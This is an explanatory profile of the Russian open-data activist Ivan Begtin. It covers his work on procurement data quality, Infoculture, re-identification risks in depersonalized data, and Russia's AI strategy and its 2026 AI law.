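# Ivan Begtin on AI regulation, state data and transparency

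## Who is Ivan Begtin, and where does the commentary appear?

Ivan Begtin is a Russian programmer and open-data activist. Open data is data that anyone may obtain, reuse and republish, in a form that software can read. Begtin co-founded Infoculture (Информационная культура, "Information Culture"), a Russian non-governmental organisation that works on open data and digital preservation. Since at least 2009 he has examined what the Russian state publishes about its purchases, spending and services. He writes mostly in Russian, on a Telegram channel and a blog, and occasionally in English for open-data groups abroad.

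### From procurement software to open data

Begtin came to the subject through state purchasing. He worked as a programmer, systems architect and project manager at several Russian system integration companies, which combine software and equipment into working systems for clients. The Open Knowledge Foundation, an international non-profit that promotes open data, credits him with more than six years of work on electronic government and procurement automation, the software state bodies use to announce tenders, take bids and record contracts. He also founded OpenGovData.ru, a project on government data, and joined the foundation's working group on the same subject.

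Begtin's engineering background shows in his later complaints. Many are about the records themselves, such as wrong identification codes, broken files, and statistics that nobody outside the agency can get in a usable form.

### What makes data open

Definitions of open data vary, but they generally require that anyone can access, use and share the data freely, according to Parkhimovich and Gritsenko's *Open Government Data in Russia* (2021). The World Bank's *Unleashing the Potential of Open Data in Russia* (2015) adds that the data should be online in a machine-readable digital format. For a procurement contract, for example, the format matters as much as permission to use the data.

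Suppose a ministry buys milk for its canteens and publishes the signed contract as a scanned page. A person can read the price, but the file holds only a picture of the text. To learn how much one dairy earned from the state in a year, someone would have to open every scan and copy out the figures by hand. If the ministry instead published each contract as a row in a table, with columns for the buyer, the supplier's tax number, the goods, the price and the date, a short program could find that dairy's rows among millions of contracts and add up the prices. Dateno's *Introduction*, the guide to a dataset search engine that Begtin co-founded, makes the same distinction between tables and labelled text formats (CSV, JSON, XML), which are for processing, and PDF and word-processor documents, which are mainly for people to read. In this usage, a dataset is a structured collection of records that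 someone publishes or uses as one unit.

In *Russian open data*, an essay in English for European readers, Begtin (2013) wrote that Russia had published its state procurement data as about 21 million XML documents, or 400 gigabytes once unpacked. He and his colleagues processed all of it and produced reports in 2009, 2011 and 2013. They found errors in the supplier's details in about 1.3% of contracts and in the description in about 5%. By his account, the 2011 report led to meetings with the Federal Treasury, the agency then responsible for publishing the contracts, which started its own data-quality project and fixed the most critical errors.

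The essay also describes what Begtin calls "blind procurement", in which some officials hid federal tenders by misspelling them on purpose. All federal tenders appeared on a single website, zakupki.gov.ru, and suppliers found them by searching it. One trick was to swap Cyrillic letters for Latin ones that look the same. If an official typed a Latin "o" in молоко, the Russian word for milk, the word looked unchanged on the screen, but the computer stored a different character, so a search for milk missed the tender. Other officials put hyphens in the middle of words or made as many as ten mistakes in a sentence. Working with an association of procurement institutions and the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, Begtin found about 12,000 cases and about ten such tricks. Prosecutors and procurement inspectors then audited the bodies involved.

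Those tenders were always on a public website, but suppliers could not find them using the search box. An analyst with the full set of records could write a program to flag every word that mixes two alphabets. Access to the whole dataset, not just a search page, is a large part of what open-data activists ask for.

Open data also depends on permission to reuse it, which a publisher grants in a licence. In *An open government update from Russia*, an English-language post from the early period of the government's open data council, Begtin's list of unsolved problems included Russia's failure to adopt open licences and the fact that such licences did not fit Russian law. Without a licence, people may be able to download a table easily but be unsure whether they may republish it.

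### Infoculture: critic, adviser and contractor

Infoculture has campaigned for public information since 2012, when the Russian government was also interested in the idea. In March 2012 Begtin wrote to foreign colleagues about a working group that President Dmitry Medvedev had set up. The mailing-list exchange survives as the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Some thoughts about Russian Open Government and Open Data* (2012). Begtin and other Infoculture co-founders later joined a council on open data under the government's commission on openness. He also joined the government's Expert Council and the Civil Council of the Federal Treasury, the agency whose contract records he had been correcting.

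By September 2013, Begtin was signing himself as the Open Knowledge Foundation's ambassador for Russia. Russia formally joined the foundation's network the following month, according to the foundation's records. Work with ministries continued for some time. In *BudgetApps*, Begtin (2015) told the foundation's readers that Infoculture and the Ministry of Finance had opened a contest on 23 December 2014 for applications built on the ministry's published data.

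Infoculture's *Публичный отчёт за 2020 год* (2021), its public report for 2020, shows how closely the group was tied to the state financially. Infoculture, which grades the state on openness, took in about 20.3 million roubles that year. About half of this, some 10.4 million, came from one state contract for teaching materials and 13 "data maps" of fields such as health care, energy and transport, for use at the presidential academy that trains Russian officials (РАНХиГС). Donations and grants brought in 7.4 million. There is little sign that the contract made the group more lenient. In the same year, a joint report by Infoculture, the Accounts Chamber (the state audit body) and a policy research centre placed 38 of 72 federal agencies in the low-openness group. Still, Begtin was writing about Russian government data as someone who had advised the government and sold work to it.

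Two of the projects have confusingly similar names. Госзатраты ("State expenditures"), at clearspending.ru, is Infoculture's site for looking up public contracts, subsidies and grants. According to the 2020 report, its database held 43 million contracts, 323,000 state customers and 1.8 million suppliers, and the site drew 1.2 million visitors during the year. Spending.gov.ru is a portal on government spending at a state web address. Begtin called it his latest project in an undated profile on DEV Community, a site for programmers.

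The Russian National Digital Archive keeps copies of websites and other digital material that may soon disappear. Infoculture dates the archive to 2017, but Begtin's profile on the job site Remote OK lists his work on it from 2016. The archive became more urgent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Begtin told the independent Russian news outlet Meduza in *Russia's open-data regression* (2022) that he and his colleagues were concentrating on saving the output of newly banned media before it went offline.

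### Armenia and dataset search

Begtin has since moved his work to Armenia. The undated Remote OK profile gives Armenia as his location. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Open Knowledge in Armenia*, also undated, lists him as founder of Open Data Armenia and of the portal opendata.am, and as co-founder and chief technology officer of Dateno. It describes his service on the Russian councils in the past tense.

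Dateno is a search engine for datasets. It reads the descriptions that publishers attach to their datasets, across thousands of catalogues, and rewrites them into one common structure so that users can filter tens of millions of entries by place, subject and other attributes. Ordinary search engines are poor at finding data because they index the words on a page. They cannot easily tell a table from a page that discusses one, and they do not check whether a file is in a usable format or under a licence that permits reuse. Begtin knows the problem of hard-to-find data from the milk tender with the false letter, a record that existed but that nobody could find.

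The latest dated evidence of his roles comes from spring 2025. The programme of Open Data Armenia's *Open Data Day Armenia 2025* (2025) lists Begtin as opening the event on 5 March with Vasily Burov, a Dateno co-founder according to Product Hunt's *Dateno*. The 20 April 2025 version of Dateno's *Data portals registry*, a public list of the world's data catalogues, names Begtin as its contact. His position at Infoculture is a little less certain. Meduza called him the foundation's director in July 2022, and an undated Product Hunt entry gives his title as "CEO, Infoculture", but the foundation's Armenian page mentions him only as a co-founder.

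### The venues, and how far to trust each

Begtin gives his Telegram channel, "begtin", as his contact address on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Telegram channel is a feed where the owner posts and followers read. Posts tend to be short and quick, so one written on the day a bill appears is good evidence of his first reaction but rather weak evidence of his settled opinion, particularly as the bill may change before it passes.

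On DEV Community, Begtin describes his blog, begtin.tech, as covering Russian government data and IT. He publishes on both the blog and his channel without an editor, so they are the best sources for what he thinks.

Infoculture's reports are better evidence of fact than of Begtin's personal opinion. *Open Data Annual Report* (Begtin, Vovk and Sakoyan, 2016), for instance, sets out a methodology and a list of key datasets before assessing how open Russian data was in 2015, so readers can see how the results were reached. Begtin wrote that report with two colleagues, and Infoculture produced its main studies of 2020 with partners that included the Accounts Chamber and, for a guide to open-data practice, Microsoft as a sponsor. The wording of such reports is therefore what several parties could accept. Most of this work is in Russian, though the 2015 study also has a short English version.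 Infoculture's direct audience was modest. At the time of the 2020 report, it had 5,069 newsletter subscribers, 3,098 Facebook followers and fewer than a thousand followers on its own Telegram channel, which is separate from Begtin's.

He also writes articles alone, which allow for a longer argument than a channel post. One is *Приватность в открытых данных* ("Privacy in open data", 2022), a Russian-language article on the site of the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, which lists him as head of Infoculture.

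Talks reach officials and specialists. Infoculture's Open Data Day in Moscow on 6–7 March 2020 had 576 participants and 78 speakers, including people from the Treasury, the Accounts Chamber and the culture ministry. In June 2020 the group held online discussions on privacy, including leaks from state information systems and the tracking of citizens during the pandemic. An event programme shows only that Begtin spoke or that his organisation ran the event, so a recording or quotation is needed to establish what he said.

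Begtin's quotations in the press reach readers through journalists and translators. Margarita Lyutova interviewed him for Meduza, and Sam Breazeale then abridged and translated the interview; bracketed dots mark some of the cuts. The quotations probably preserve the gist of what he said, but their exact wording is less reliable. Other coverage reports his findings more than his opinions. Afifi-Sabet's article *Sensitive data of 2.25 million Russians exposed online*, written for the British technology site ITPro, describes Begtin's research into personal data on Russian government websites.

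The date of a statement by Begtin matters as much as the venue, because a remark from one year can't be taken as his view in another. In his 2013 essay he was "absolutely sure" that every Russian region would have an open data portal within a year. Nine years later he joked to Meduza that open data in Russia had its best period before 2012, when Vladimir Putin was prime minister.

### When AI enters

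No dated text by Begtin on AI has been found, so it is unclear when AI became a regular subject of the channel or the blog. Infoculture's earliest dated involvement with AI was in 2020 and was slight. Its experts helped with the method of a thinking contest, "Марафон мышления", whose theme that year was AI. On 28 November 2020, Infoculture and the digital-rights group RosKomSvoboda ran a session at the All-Russian Civic Forum that touched on "algorithmic openness", roughly the disclosure of how state information systems produce their results. Infoculture called this an important problem that few people were yet discussing. Begtin's published remark from the session was about how the state handles citizens' data and did not mention algorithms. By April 2025, Dateno's registry had a category for machine learning catalogues, which hold material for training and testing AI models, alongside its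 categories for government portals and maps.

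## What does Begtin argue about open data, personal data and AI?

Begtin's position on AI comes from his older complaint that published state records are often too faulty or too hard to find to be very useful. He made this complaint about Russian procurement data for years before he wrote about AI agents.

### From checking contracts to a national data infrastructure

In his 2013 essay, Begtin treated publishing data as the first step in correcting it. Outsiders download the records, find mistakes and report them, and the agency fixes them. This happened with the Treasury's contract records and, on a smaller scale, in Moscow. The city had put about 170 datasets with map coordinates on its portal. Volunteers from the Russian branch of OpenStreetMap, a free map built by its users, found about 22 problems, including broken files and wrong coordinates. City officials soon fixed most of them.

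This only works if the agency responds, and Begtin named two that did not. In his view, the archive agency made no effort to preserve digital archives, and the statistics office avoided releasing good figures, especially for municipalities. Even at his most hopeful, he thought that officials had little motivation to open data and that the regions were acting because the federal government forced them to.

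Two years later, Begtin and colleagues tried to measure Russian open data as a whole. They looked for data in each of the 14 priority areas of the Open Data Charter, which the G8 group of large economies signed in 2013. The areas range from company registers and crime to health and transport. They checked whether the data were online, up to date, easy to download, machine-readable and under an open licence.

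They found at least some official data in 12 of the 14 areas. The exceptions were academic research, where non-profits did most of the publishing, and international development. The data was less open than that count suggests, because it includes the company register, which users had to pay for, and the Russian Railways timetable, which people could read on a web page but not download. The most common flaw was the lack of an open licence.

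The team's second check covered 33 of the Ministry of Economic Development's own information systems, because the ministry was the key agency for open data policy. Three systems offered all their public data as open data, five offered some and 25 offered none. Small and large systems count equally here, so the figures are better evidence of the ministry's habits than of how much data it held back.

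The team also cited the Global Open Data Index, a ranking by the Open Knowledge Foundation. Russia scored 43% in both 2013 and 2014 but fell from 32nd place to 45th. Some of that fall may reflect the index's growth from 60 places to 97.

Begtin and his colleagues' most ambitious proposal was a national data infrastructure. The state would set out which strategic data it holds, how it organises them and who may use them, and would link related datasets. They also proposed separate councils for activists, who wanted an accountable state, and for businesses, which wanted usable data. Companies were already lobbying for legally restricted records, such as citizens' utility payments, which banks could use to score borrowers.

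The report's economic argument is less convincing. Begtin and his colleagues argued that the state only had to publish data, because society would then build useful services at no extra cost to the state. Yet they also asked for a state grant programme, since non-profit data projects in Russia had almost no other funding.

### Why the data closed again

By 2022 Begtin had a bleaker explanation of why Russia had opened its data. He told Meduza that much of the effort had served foreign policy. Russia's leaders wanted to join the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that gives weight to freedom of information, and Putin signed the G8 charter. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the G8 expelled it and the OECD application stalled. Begtin also saw a domestic motive, since new advisory bodies could absorb some of the middle-class people who had protested in Moscow and St Petersburg.

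Begtin gave this account in hindsight, since in January 2016 he and his colleagues were still urging Russia to join the charter's international successor. But it helps explain why the decline was uneven. Some things vanished at once, while cheap portals survived because officials kept updating them out of habit. Many registers survived because companies use them to check one another. Begtin called their value to investigative journalists a "side effect".

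Journalists' investigations could still lead the state to close data. In 2020 the names of the founders of Russian NGOs disappeared from the state register of legal entities. Begtin linked this to investigations that had connected certain NGOs to people suspected of corruption. The change affected more than 200,000 organisations, and he said it could harm ordinary ones, for example when they apply for loans. A bank that can't find an NGO's founders in the register may refuse the loan, because it can't rule out that one of them has unpaid debts.

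After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, sanctioned companies took down pages about their board members, and the Treasury stopped publishing some monthly budget reports. Begtin said the state wanted to frustrate sanctions and avoid panic about the economy. There is good evidence for the first motive, since officials openly cited sanctions when the Finance Ministry planned to let more than 1,300 companies withhold information. The second is Begtin's own interpretation.

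Begtin returned to the politics of openness in a 2026 issue of his Substack newsletter, *Архивы Вики проектов* ("Archives of wiki projects"). The United States had just left the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose members make commitments on transparency. He did not expect this to end American openness projects, because few of them had ever depended on international commitments, though he said Russia's had. In the same issue, he wrote that political decisions in Russia now clearly outweighed economic ones, and cited new internet restrictions as an example. If he is right, businesses' need for a register protects it less than it used to.

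### What AI needs from open data

Begtin's remarks on AI and data are scattered through short newsletter items. *Работа с открытыми данными* ("Working with open data"), a Russian guide from about 2020, contains a fuller version of the argument. The guide's foreword is unsigned, so the wording there is not evidence of Begtin's personal view.

The guide describes open data as "free fuel" for AI. A program that learns from examples needs a great many of them, preferably from real problems, and state bodies collect such records in the course of their work. Begtin used nearly the same image in his PIR Center essay, but there the "information fuel" was for businesses in general.

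Their other reason is that public training data let people compare and check results. Suppose two companies each report that their program spots pneumonia on 90% of X-rays. If each used its own private images, one set may have been easier. With a public set, a third party can run both programs on the same images.

Both reasons assume that the data are sound, but the guide acknowledges that much of the Russian data was not. It criticises formats that hinder analysis, unreliable records, and secrecy or personal-data labels that the contents did not always justify. For example, a model trained on the contracts in Begtin's procurement work would learn from the wrong supplier codes along with the right ones.

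In *Исследовательские данные Швеции* ("Swedish research data"), another 2026 issue of the newsletter, Begtin reviewed a specification for "data products", which are data packaged with documentation and one or more ways to access them. He wanted the documentation to come in two versions, one for people and one for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent comparing milk prices across regions, for example, must find out which address to query, what each column means and whether the prices include tax. A person could phone the agency to ask, but an agent working alone depends on what the publisher has written down.

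He also observed that the only really successful businesses connected with open data sell the infrastructure around it. One example is Hugging Face, which he describes as the largest host of data for training AI. Another is Esri, which makes mapping software. Cities buy its services and set up an open data portal as an extra. This complicates the "free fuel" argument, because a small developer may get the data for free and still depend on a large company to store and deliver it.

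Begtin noted that tools for monitoring language model use connect to all the main services worldwide but not to Russian ones such as Yandex's and Sber's, which is a further obstacle for Russian developers.

AI can also make open data easier to inspect. Begtin pointed to FlowDataGouv, an analysis of 74,000 datasets and 384,000 linked resources on the French government portal. The analysis, done between January and March 2026 with the help of the AI assistants Mistral and Claude, found about 14,000 dead links, fewer than 4% of the total. Begtin thought AI assistants had made studies like this much easier. If so, the outside checking he described in 2013 now takes much less work, at least in countries where the data are still online.

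### How a file without names can identify people

Begtin's main text on privacy is the PIR Center essay. It is probably older than the 2022 date of the online file, because its opening paragraphs match the introduction to the 2015 report almost word for word. The full version of that report was also meant to discuss "privacy in open data", which is the essay's exact title.

Begtin warned there about re-identification, working out who a record describes by combining several datasets. The risk arises when a dataset leaves the controlled environment of the agency that holds it. Few anonymized datasets were public in Russia at the time, so he was writing mostly about data that might be released later, including anonymized census records.

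This example is not Begtin's. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, half are men, half are women, and dates of birth are spread evenly over 80 years. A clinic publishes its visit records without names but with each patient's sex, date of birth and diagnosis. The chance that nobody else in town shares a given person's sex and date of birth is (1 − 1/k)⁹⁹⁹⁹, where k is the number of possible combinations of the two.

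| Details in the file | Possible combinations | Average people per combination | Share of residents who are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and year of birth | 160 | about 63 | almost none |
| Sex, month and year of birth | 1,920 | about 5 | about 0.5% |
| Sex and full date of birth | about 58,400 | about 0.2 | about 84% |

To put a name to a unique record, someone has to match it against a second list with names and birthdays, perhaps from a social network. Removing the day of birth protects most people, but not completely. If all five women born in May 1961 have the same diagnosis, anyone who knows one of them learns her diagnosis without working out which record is hers.

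### What Russian law calls depersonalized

Russia's personal-data law, Federal Law 152-FZ, defines depersonalization as steps that make it impossible to tell whose data they are without additional information. This is a lower bar than many readers might expect. *Big data по-русски и обезличивание ПДн в 2025 г* (Ratushny, 2024), a slide deck for specialists, presents this definition alongside an order from the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, which requires that the data also remain fit for processing. Ratushny is the data protection officer of Ozon, a large online retailer.

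These two requirements conflict. A full date of birth makes the clinic's file more useful to a researcher but also makes most of the patients unique. According to the 2020 guide, Russian law had no separate term for anonymized data, meaning data that nobody can trace back to a person. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does make that distinction. A file in which a company has replaced names with codes and kept the key is a typical example of data that can be connected to a person only with "additional information."

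In August 2024 Russia amended the law through Federal Law 233-FZ. The changes took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Новые требования к обезличиванию персональных данных* (Sorokina, 2025), which explains them to companies that have to comply. The digital ministry can now require a company to depersonalize personal data it holds and transfer it to a state information system. According to X-Compliance's *Минцифры РФ разработало правила формирования наборов обезличенных данных*, the ministry's stated purposes include scientific work and state tasks such as deciding where to build roads and schools.

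Only state bodies could use the system for the first year, according to Ratushny, and the FSB, Russia's security service, has a veto. On that timetable, Russian citizens and companies that meet the law's conditions became eligible in September 2026. They work on the data inside the system and may not take copies away. These depersonalized data are therefore not open data. Developers cannot train models on them without approval, and outsiders cannot check them for errors as Begtin checked the contracts.

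Legal scholars have also had doubts about the changes. In *К вопросу о правовом режиме обезличенных персональных данных*, Zhirnova and Soldatkina (2024) linked the subject to efforts to create a "regulatory paradise" for AI developers and judged that not all the recent changes had succeeded.

### The Moscow experiment and state datasets

Moscow tested special access to depersonalized data before the rest of the country. Federal Law 123-FZ of April 2020 set up a special legal regime for AI in the city, to run for five years from 1 July 2020. Companies and sole traders working on AI could apply to join a register. Those on the register could process depersonalized personal data under the experiment's rules, but could not pass it to non-participants.

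The 2024 amendments changed both the national law and the Moscow law. Article 6.1 of the Moscow law allows face images and voice recordings to be transferred without the person's consent, as Olifirenko discusses in *Legal Regulation of the Processing and Use of Faces and Voices…* (2025). Faces are hard to depersonalize because deleting the name from a photograph does little if a friend or a face-recognition program can still identify the person.

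The original five-year term ended on 1 July 2025. Two months later, national rules on depersonalized data took effect and created a nationwide state-run system for accessing this data. It is unclear whether Moscow's participants kept any special rights.

The government also planned datasets specifically for AI developers. ICT.Moscow's *Russian AI Developers to be Granted Access to Government Datasets* (2021) describes three planned classes: public data; depersonalized confidential data, including banking, medical and tax records; and data containing state secrets. State operators would choose the sources, depersonalize the records and grant access to developers who justified their request. Creating one dataset would cost at least a million roubles. Under the draft timetable in RUSSOFT's *Russian AI developers to be granted access to government datasets*, the classes would open between 2022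 and 2024.

There is no known comment by Begtin on the Moscow experiment, the 2024 amendments or these planned datasets, and so no known official or company reply to him. The plan differs from the model in the 2020 guide because even public data would come through a state operator. In the guide's model, anyone can obtain the training data and use them to check a result.

### Do openness and privacy conflict?

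Begtin's clearest example of a conflict between open data and personal data comes from his own project, Госзатраты, Infoculture's site on public spending, which gathers contract records automatically. He wrote that at least one citizen a month had asked the site to delete their personal data. Many were former sole traders. When a company closes, only its status in the register changes, but a sole trader who closes the business still has their name on the old contracts and now regards themselves as a private individual.

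Both sides have a reasonable case. Taxpayers have an interest in knowing who received public money, even after the business has closed. The former trader may have sold a school some furniture years ago, and the contract still appears whenever someone searches for their name. Begtin presented this as a gap between sets of rules and did not explain in the essay how Infoculture answered the requests.

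He endorsed principles from the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, including the principle that open data should be encouraged but privacy comes first. Applied strictly, that principle could support hiding the NGO founders' names, which he criticised in 2022. His bank example suggests a way to reconcile the principle with his criticism. A founder's name in the register has a public function that a patient's date of birth in a clinic's file does not, because other people rely on the name to decide whether to deal with the organisation.

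Begtin's aims of opening state data and protecting personal data support each other when it comes to document formats. He blamed PDF files for making state data hard to use and privacy breaches hard to find, since someone has to read the documents to find a passport number that an official published by mistake. If the data were in a well-structured table, a program could flag a column of passport numbers in seconds. But the same program would help anyone harvesting those numbers, so the agency needs to run it before publication.

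The conflict is hardest to avoid in the local data that Begtin most wants. He told Meduza that detailed figures on medicine, schools and crime would help people decide where to live or ask the police for a security camera. He praised Kazakhstan for putting crime data online from 2016 and Mexico for publishing data on the quality of every school since 2013. Such figures can describe places without listing individuals, which removes much of the risk. But the smaller the place, the more a total reveals about each person in it. If a street has one recorded assault, the neighbours may well know the victim. In his essay, Begtin calls for common rules on handling all kinds of data, but he does not set a minimum size for the groups about which an agency may publish figures.

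## What does Begtin say about AI strategies, ethics codes and laws in Russia and abroad?

There is no known comment by Begtin on the National AI Strategy, Russia's experimental legal regimes, the AI ethics code, the 2026 AI law or the EU AI Act, though he may have reacted to some of them on his Telegram channel. One draft of the 2026 law would have let approved AI models train on state data, and he has written about access to state data for years.

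### Goals, exemptions and a voluntary code

Russia released its National AI Strategy in October 2019. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), describes it as a presidential decree with goals for 2024 and 2030 that are meant to make the country a leading AI power. The president approved an updated version in February 2024. *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), from Институт развития информационного общества, put the benefit to the economy at up to 11.2 trillion roubles.

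Two federal projects under the national Digital Economy programme, one of them called "Artificial Intelligence", support the strategy. Law.asia's *Development of AI regulations in Russia* points out that these documents only set out strategic goals, so developers had to look elsewhere for usable rules.

Some of those rules came in 2020 with Federal Law 258-FZ, which created experimental legal regimes. These are temporary, supervised exemptions from named legal rules that let a company test technology the rules would otherwise block. For example, a company might get permission to run driverless lorries on one road even though traffic law requires a driver. The exemption covers only participants in the test.

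Russian companies and institutions began signing the AI ethics code in 2021. The code is voluntary and not legally binding. According to its official site, *AI Ethics Code*, it applies only to civil uses of AI. The code's text, *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021), covers the design, testing and use of AI where Russian law and technical regulations do not already apply.

Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024) reported that Alexander Khinshtein, then chair of the State Duma's information policy committee, welcomed the ethics declarations that businesses had accepted but wanted a separate AI law that would not hamper development. He counted only two Russian laws that mentioned AI, both in passing.

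### The March 2026 draft

The digital ministry published a draft law on AI on 18 March 2026 and took public comments until 15 April. On 20 March, the law firm KKMP described it in a note as Russia's first framework federal law on the use of AI. Soloviova (2026), in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, explained that it would place duties on developers, service owners and users. The draft had a separate list of duties for each of these roles and for a fourth, the operator of an AI system.

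KKMP gave examples of how a business could work out its role. A pharmacy chain that pays to use another company's language model and adds its own instructions, filters and search would have been an operator. If it then put the resulting chatbot on its website for customers, it would also have been a service owner, and would have had both sets of duties without ever training a model. The company that trained the model would have been the developer, and the customers would have been users.

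T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, a critical article from a science news outlet, treated the draft as a plan to control what people ask AI models and what the models answer. It also explained that the most effective way for a developer to censor a model is to remove a subject, such as the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, from the training data. But the model may then make up plausible answers about the subject, so developers usually train on fuller data and adjust the model's answers afterwards.

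The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises on civil law, also objected to some of the draft's provisions, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What the Duma passed in July

By May, the bill had a new provision that would let models with "national" or "sovereign" status train on state data with approval from the FSB and FSTEC, the agency that oversees technical information security. The news site www1.ru (2026) reported this, citing the newspaper *Kommersant*. A developer without either status would have gained no new access to state data. The same version of the bill made AI owners and operators responsible for information security and limited the label "trusted" to models on a special register. It is unclear whether the training-data provision is in the final text.

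In June the ministry's bill shrank to 13 articles. It no longer required labelling and left copyright and liability for later, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). The new rules would apply only to large foundation models with more than a billion parameters. Foundation models are models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The threshold is fairly low, since a billion parameters in a common two-byte format take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

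To count as sovereign, a model must be developed entirely by a Russian legal entity and run on infrastructure in Russia. A model built on a foreign one, even one that is free to download, would presumably not qualify. Only sovereign and national models would receive state support.

The State Duma passed the amended bill on 8 July 2026. Its title now referred to "supporting the development" of AI instead of "state regulation", and Denuo described it as a framework that mainly offers developers incentives. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) likewise found that the focus had moved from the whole AI market to large foundation models. The pharmacy chain, which had duties under two headings in the March version, would probably have few or none under this one.

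The upper house also approved the law, which went to the president on 17 July. It is unclear whether he has signed it.

Lighter duties may not make the largest developers more independent. In *Russia's place in the AI race*, Pozychanyuk summed up the bill's message to the industry as "if you want to prosper, work with the state", since support would go to models under close state oversight. This criticism still applies after the June cuts, because the two statuses that bring support remained. T-invariant's objection is harder to apply to the reduced bill, since it concerned the much broader March draft.

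### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. In June 2026 the EU was still working on many of the detailed rules needed to apply it, according to AI Centre MGIMO's *Digital economy* (2026), a brief from a Moscow university.
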